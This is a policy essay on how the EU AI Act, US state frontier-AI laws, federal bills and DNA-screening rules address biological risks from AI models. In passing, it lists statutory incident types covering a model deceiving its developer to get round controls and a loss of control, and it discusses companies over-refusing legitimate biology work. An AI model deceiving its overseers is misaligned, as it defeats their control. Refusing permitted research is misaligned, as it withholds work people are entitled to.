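In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argued that these rules leave developers too much freedom over how they test for biological risk and what they tell the EU's AI Office. One problem is that the office can't easily compare developers' results. Suppose one developer reports that its model doubled beginners' scores on a written plan, and another reports that its model beat 95% of virologists on an exam. The office couldn't tell from these results which model is more dangerous.

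GovAI also criticizes developers for mostly testing the public version of a model. An approved biologist may get the same model with looser safeguards, so these tests reveal little about what that biologist, or someone who stole the biologist's account, could do with it. Finally, the AI Office learns little about how a company monitors worrying biological findings, who hears about them and how the company responds.

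GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release
- report how well safeguards hold up against biological misuse
- link each capability threshold to a named response
- report biological uplift in a standard format

Linking thresholds to responses would be the easiest proposal to adopt because it needs no new science. The standard format is also a good idea, but for now developers could report little in it beyond computer tests and small trials.

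GovAI has an interest in the subject because it belongs to a consortium that the AI Office chose to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. SecureBio (2026), another member, announced the selection in February. Comparable results would make the consortium's work easier, but they would help other readers just as much.

The EU rules have a larger gap for specialised biological tools. The AI Office's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video, whereas a protein-design model generates sequences. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* points out that this is hard to reconcile with the Act, whose criteria for systemic risk explicitly include models that work with biological sequences. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026),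 in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examined one protein model and concluded that its developer should have the Act's duties for models with systemic risk. They also found the Act's wording ambiguous, so a developer can reasonably believe it has no such duties.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws share most of their definitions. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heavier duties fall only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them:

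| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report one that poses imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
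| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Register with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon is one of the listed causes. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes information that is already public in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The exclusion covers a chatbot that repeats a textbook, but not one whose answer is otherwise available only from an open-weight model. This limit matters more as open models catch up with closed ones.

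California requires a large developer's framework to explain how it sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside testers. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may black out trade secrets or information that would endanger public safety if published, but must give its reasons. Every three months, it must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The public doesn't see these summaries, but they give outsiders some protection against a lab quietly keeping a more dangerous model for itself.

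The company writes its own framework, so it can also weaken it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that in early 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause or stop in some circumstances and adopted reporting and plans for reducing risk instead. California's law permits such a change if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that transparency alone isn't enough. That is right if the aim is to prevent a dangerous release, though publishing a promise does make it easier to enforce.

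Illinois will also require an audit of whether companies keep those promises. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and the audit report must describe any material failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Such an audit might catch a lapse like the 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters, if the company's framework had promised those filters. It wouldn't determine whether Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is in the right place, because the auditor only checks compliance.

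### Would suspected biological misuse be reportable?

California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

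Illinois uses essentially the same list. None of Anthropic's five published cases fits it, because nobody was hurt, no weights were stolen and nobody lost control of a model. From what journalists have reported, the conversations in which hundreds of ChatGPT users asked about poisons and biological weapons wouldn't count either. The 24-hour rule doesn't extend to any of these cases, since it only shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents.

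Even a real attack might not meet the law's definition. The 2001 anthrax letters caused well under the law's threshold of 50 casualties. If an AI model had given the sender expert help, the developer's duty to report might have depended on how a court valued the damage to contaminated buildings. The theft of a model's weights would also fall outside the definition if it hadn't yet led to any injuries.

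The EU's position is less certain. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems rather than the models inside them, and it centres on harm that has already happened. The Commission's reading also includes cybersecurity breaches, which should cover the theft of model weights before anyone is hurt. LawAI finds this reading persuasive but notes that it doesn't bind companies or courts. Neither version clearly covers a case in which a virologist's grant application worries a company's investigators, and GovAI's recommendation to create a reporting process for biological risk suggests that no good one exists.

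There are sensible reasons not to require companies to report every suspicion. Companies often can't tell what a user intends, and a broad duty could bury the useful reports, as it has with reports from American banks. A narrower duty could apply when a company bans an account over its biology work and the company's own specialists still think the work might contribute to a weapon. The company could report those few cases in confidence and publish only the yearly total. This duty would probably have required Anthropic to report the chikungunya case, which it shared with the authorities voluntarily.

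Employees have somewhat more freedom than their employers. Illinois protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from catastrophic risk, even if the company hasn't broken the law. An employee who believed managers were ignoring a serious biological case could therefore report it to the state.

### The three bills in Congress

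*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as they stood in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Don Beyer and others |
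| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Approval before every release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet government safety standards |
| Republican support | None formally | None | One sponsor |

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three contains a test specific to biology. Their effect on biology would depend on what the new regulator decided to measure.

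The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the version of FRONTIER introduced in July. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which could read their unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

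In biology, weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk would be less precise than it sounds. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of a deliberately caused epidemic was so wide that two honest verifiers could pick numbers from opposite ends and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

FRONTIER would improve on the state laws in some ways. Under its July summary, stolen weights would count as an incident even if no one had been injured. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, which might include a pattern of biological misuse if the regulator wrote the rules that way. Emergency orders would require a written finding, carry a right to a hearing, and expire after 45 or 90 days. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to block foreign users.

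MONITOR would require a licence for each model release. A company could no longer decide alone whether its new model was below a biological threshold. Anthropic has repeatedly concluded that its new models were just below one. The regulator would still have to decide mainly from computer tests and expert opinion, since a laboratory trial would take too long.

SAFE AI would do the most to inform the government about what models can do. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, so officials might learn of a new biological ability while only the developer had access to it. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This liability rule suits cases like an AI agent breaking into a computer better than it suits biology, where the danger usually comes from a person who intends harm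 and asks the model for help.

Most of SAFE AI's measures would start 18 months after it became law, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. If open-weight models keep catching up at the rate they have been, the models people can download by then will probably be stronger than any that companies sell today.

OpenAI has proposed a weaker federal framework, built around making CAISI's voluntary model evaluations compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline. With its small budget, CAISI would probably miss deadlines often. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs to assess, the government could do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

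The White House has relied on voluntary agreements. In October 2026, President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord calling for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight of risks including biosecurity. Panjabi objects that the accord lets companies decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk has become serious. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

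### Compulsory screening of DNA orders

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill from January 2026, would regulate sellers of synthetic DNA rather than AI models, requiring the sellers to screen orders and customers. It would also create a NIST programme to test new rules and require an assessment of gaps in the government's powers. The bill has support from both parties but hasn't advanced since January, according to Panjabi.

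American sellers have no general legal duty to screen. A 2024 federal framework directed researchers with government funding to buy only from sellers that screened, but everyone else could still buy from any seller. In May 2025, the president ordered a revision of that framework. As of August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues still described significant gaps while the government worked on replacements for its biosecurity rules.

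In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI joined more than 50 other signatories in asking Congress to require screening for both DNA orders and the equipment that makes DNA. They warned that AI might "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Microsoft CEOs Call for Stricter Laws Against AI Biothreats* quotes the request but reports no call for rules on the AI models themselves.

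This omission is convenient for the AI companies. Their products create the new risk that the letter describes, but DNA sellers would do the screening and pay for it. But executives from DNA companies also signed, and companies that already screen would benefit if cheaper competitors had to do the same. The letter also doesn't prove that its signatories oppose rules on models. Amodei supports screening in addition to safeguards, and OpenAI has its own proposal for evaluations.

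Screening is also useful on its own, because it works the same way whether a customer used Claude, a downloaded model or a library. But AI can help people evade it, as the ABC-Bench results suggest. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore want sellers to check what a sequence would do, not only whether it resembles a known danger. They also want checks on buyers of benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

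The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would combine this with oversight of AI. Suppliers of risky products would have to confirm that each customer has a legitimate need, and report suspicious transactions. An advisory group would monitor biological AI models and could warn EU institutions about any that seemed to pose a "biological systemic risk". This would partly fill the AI Act's gap for specialised tools, though a warning is weaker than a duty on the developer.

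### The Belfer Center's plan and Panjabi's triggers

The Belfer Center's report, published in August 2026, is the most complete American plan for AI and biology together. Its authors call their approach "deterrence by resilience". An attacker who expects a weapon to fail, or an outbreak to be caught early, has less reason to try. For AI models, they recommend:

- federal rules for models and automated laboratories that pass set levels of computing and biological capability
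- compulsory biosecurity tests before release
- monitoring for misuse after release, with incident reporting
- tax credits, government contracts and some legal protection for companies that do more than the minimum

The rest of the plan covers sensitive biological data, safety rules for all laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, methods for tracing an outbreak to its source, and faster vaccine production.

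Adding biological capability to the criteria for which models the rules cover is an improvement, because a computing threshold catches big general-purpose models but misses small biological ones. ESM3, the protein model that Qureshi and colleagues studied, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, according to its developer, which is a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws. Few developers of such models adopt safeguards voluntarily. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI review of about 370 biological models in which fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications documented any. A capability criterion is harder to apply, however, because a regulator can count computing operations before training starts but has to test for biological capability afterwards.

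RAND published a similar plan in the same month, with nine measures. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, thinks that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (quoted in Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Both plans rely on several layers of protection because each layer is likely to fail sometimes. Neither plan settles how officials would recognise that a threshold had been crossed.

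Panjabi's proposal focuses on that question. In 2023, when he was the White House's top biosecurity official, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the signal to act, which guarded against both overreaction and neglect. Panjabi's team found no unusual rise in cases at nearby hospitals, so he advised against alerting the president.

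He wants similar signals for AI, each with its own response:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
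| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA sellers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers |

The principle is sound, but the responses would come too late if governments waited for the signals. A seller can recognise a sequence as AI-generated only if the design tool has already marked it, and screening takes years to set up, as the stalled Senate bill shows. Marking and screening should be in place before the signals appear. The signals would work better as triggers for faster responses, such as restricting a model to vetted users.

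The signals also need to be defined numerically, because "substantially" could mean many things. Even a trial as large as Active Site's left a wide range of possible effects, so governments would have to agree on the kind of trial and the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. They would also have to repeat the trial with new models to detect the signal.

### International agreements

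The Biological Weapons Convention already covers weapons designed with AI, because it bans biological agents for hostile use "whatever their origin or method of production". It binds states, but each must prevent such weapons on its own territory, which gives governments a reason to regulate companies.

The treaty permits work for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a project's legality depends on its aim. Anthropic couldn't establish that aim in any of its five cases, and the treaty has no inspectors who could. Panjabi reports that in autumn 2026 Amodei urged the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban would mostly repeat the treaty unless it added a way to check what states do with the models.

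The United States and China have started to talk about AI in general. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that they would hold regular discussions and set up a channel for AI incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a separate dialogue with China about AI-enabled biology, modelled on talks about nuclear terrorism. A separate dialogue seems more promising than a broad agreement because neither government gains if a small group starts an epidemic, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

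Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If countries agreed to disclose incidents, they could include serious biological misuse, which the state laws omit. But Britain has no general law on frontier AI to offer as an example. Without one, the compact could end up like the G7's voluntary code for AI developers, which already mentions biological risks but has no means of enforcement.

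### What the rules would reach

| Rule | Capability | Access | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers must assess and reduce risks | Mostly left to developers | AI Office receives assessments |
| State laws | No limits | Left to developers | Public sees frameworks and summaries, and states hear of critical incidents |
| FRONTIER | Emergency orders can suspend development | Emergency orders can restrict use | Verifiers see company records |
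| MONITOR | Government can block dangerous models | Government approves each release | Verifiers assess models |
| SAFE AI | Government can limit how fast capability grows | Government can block a release | Government staff work inside companies |
| DNA screening | No effect on models | Limits who can buy dangerous sequences | Sellers check orders and customers |

Most of the rules under "visibility" would show outsiders how capable a model is and how its developer manages it, but not what users are doing with it. The companies would keep nearly all of that knowledge to themselves. Incident reporting could change this, but only if "incident" were defined more broadly.

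The rules also become much less effective once weights are public. California counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it, so a covered developer must publish its assessment by the time it releases the weights, but the law cannot recall the copies afterward. A foreign developer with no business in the state may ignore the law, and one with revenue below $500 million is exempt from most of it.

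### Cost, innovation and regulatory capture

State laws on frontier models are similar, which weakens companies' complaint that a different law in every state would be expensive to follow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as using the same core template, and Latham & Watkins expects companies that comply with the first two to need only modest changes to meet most of the third. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks that extends beyond the United States.

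A single federal standard would still be simpler, but whether it would be safer depends on what it contained. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would accept one that replaced the state laws with common rules for biological risk, but warn that overriding the states without such rules would remove the few compulsory protections that exist. Political opposition to overriding state laws has grown. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on new state AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the conservative Republican Chip Roy calling federal override a "non-starter".

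The penalties may be too small. Amodei reports that biological classifiers add up to nearly 5% of the cost of running models, which would be almost $50 million a year for a company that spent $1 billion (an invented figure). If the company dropped the classifiers in breach of its own framework, any of the three states could fine it at most $1 million the first time. Bad publicity and repeated violations would add to the cost, but the fine alone would not deter the company. FRONTIER's penalty of up to $1 million a day could reach $365 million in a year.

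The objection about innovation is that fixed rules would soon be out of date and slow useful research. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, replies that FRONTIER avoids writing technical standards into law and leaves verifiers to judge each company's framework. This keeps the law flexible but makes it harder for companies to predict which frameworks will pass.

Biologists have more specific reason to worry about penalties that cover only dangerous answers, because a company that faces no penalty for wrongly refusing a question will tend to refuse too much. Anthropic's blocking of professional biology on Fable 5 shows how far companies can go even without penalties. Lawmakers could require companies to publish how often their safeguards block harmless biology and how often they miss dangerous requests. Restrictions on data also hinder legitimate research, a problem Guerra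 would reduce by giving legitimate scientists tiered access and paying for large new datasets.

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, or uses them to keep competitors out. A licence for every release, as in MONITOR, would be easiest to obtain for companies that already employ lawyers and safety teams. The proposals and state laws largely exempt small developers, which protects competition but leaves some capability outside the rules, because a small company could still train a dangerous biological model. Basing duties on what a model can do in biology, as the Belfer Center suggests, would spare most small companies without exempting the few that train dangerous models.

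Capture could also happen through the auditors, because developers would choose and pay them. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to have both the technical knowledge and the independence that Illinois requires. FRONTIER would require Congress's audit office to report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent. SAFE AI would avoid having developers pay auditors by using government staff, but it would need many more of them than CAISI has now, and the companies could offer them better-paid jobs.
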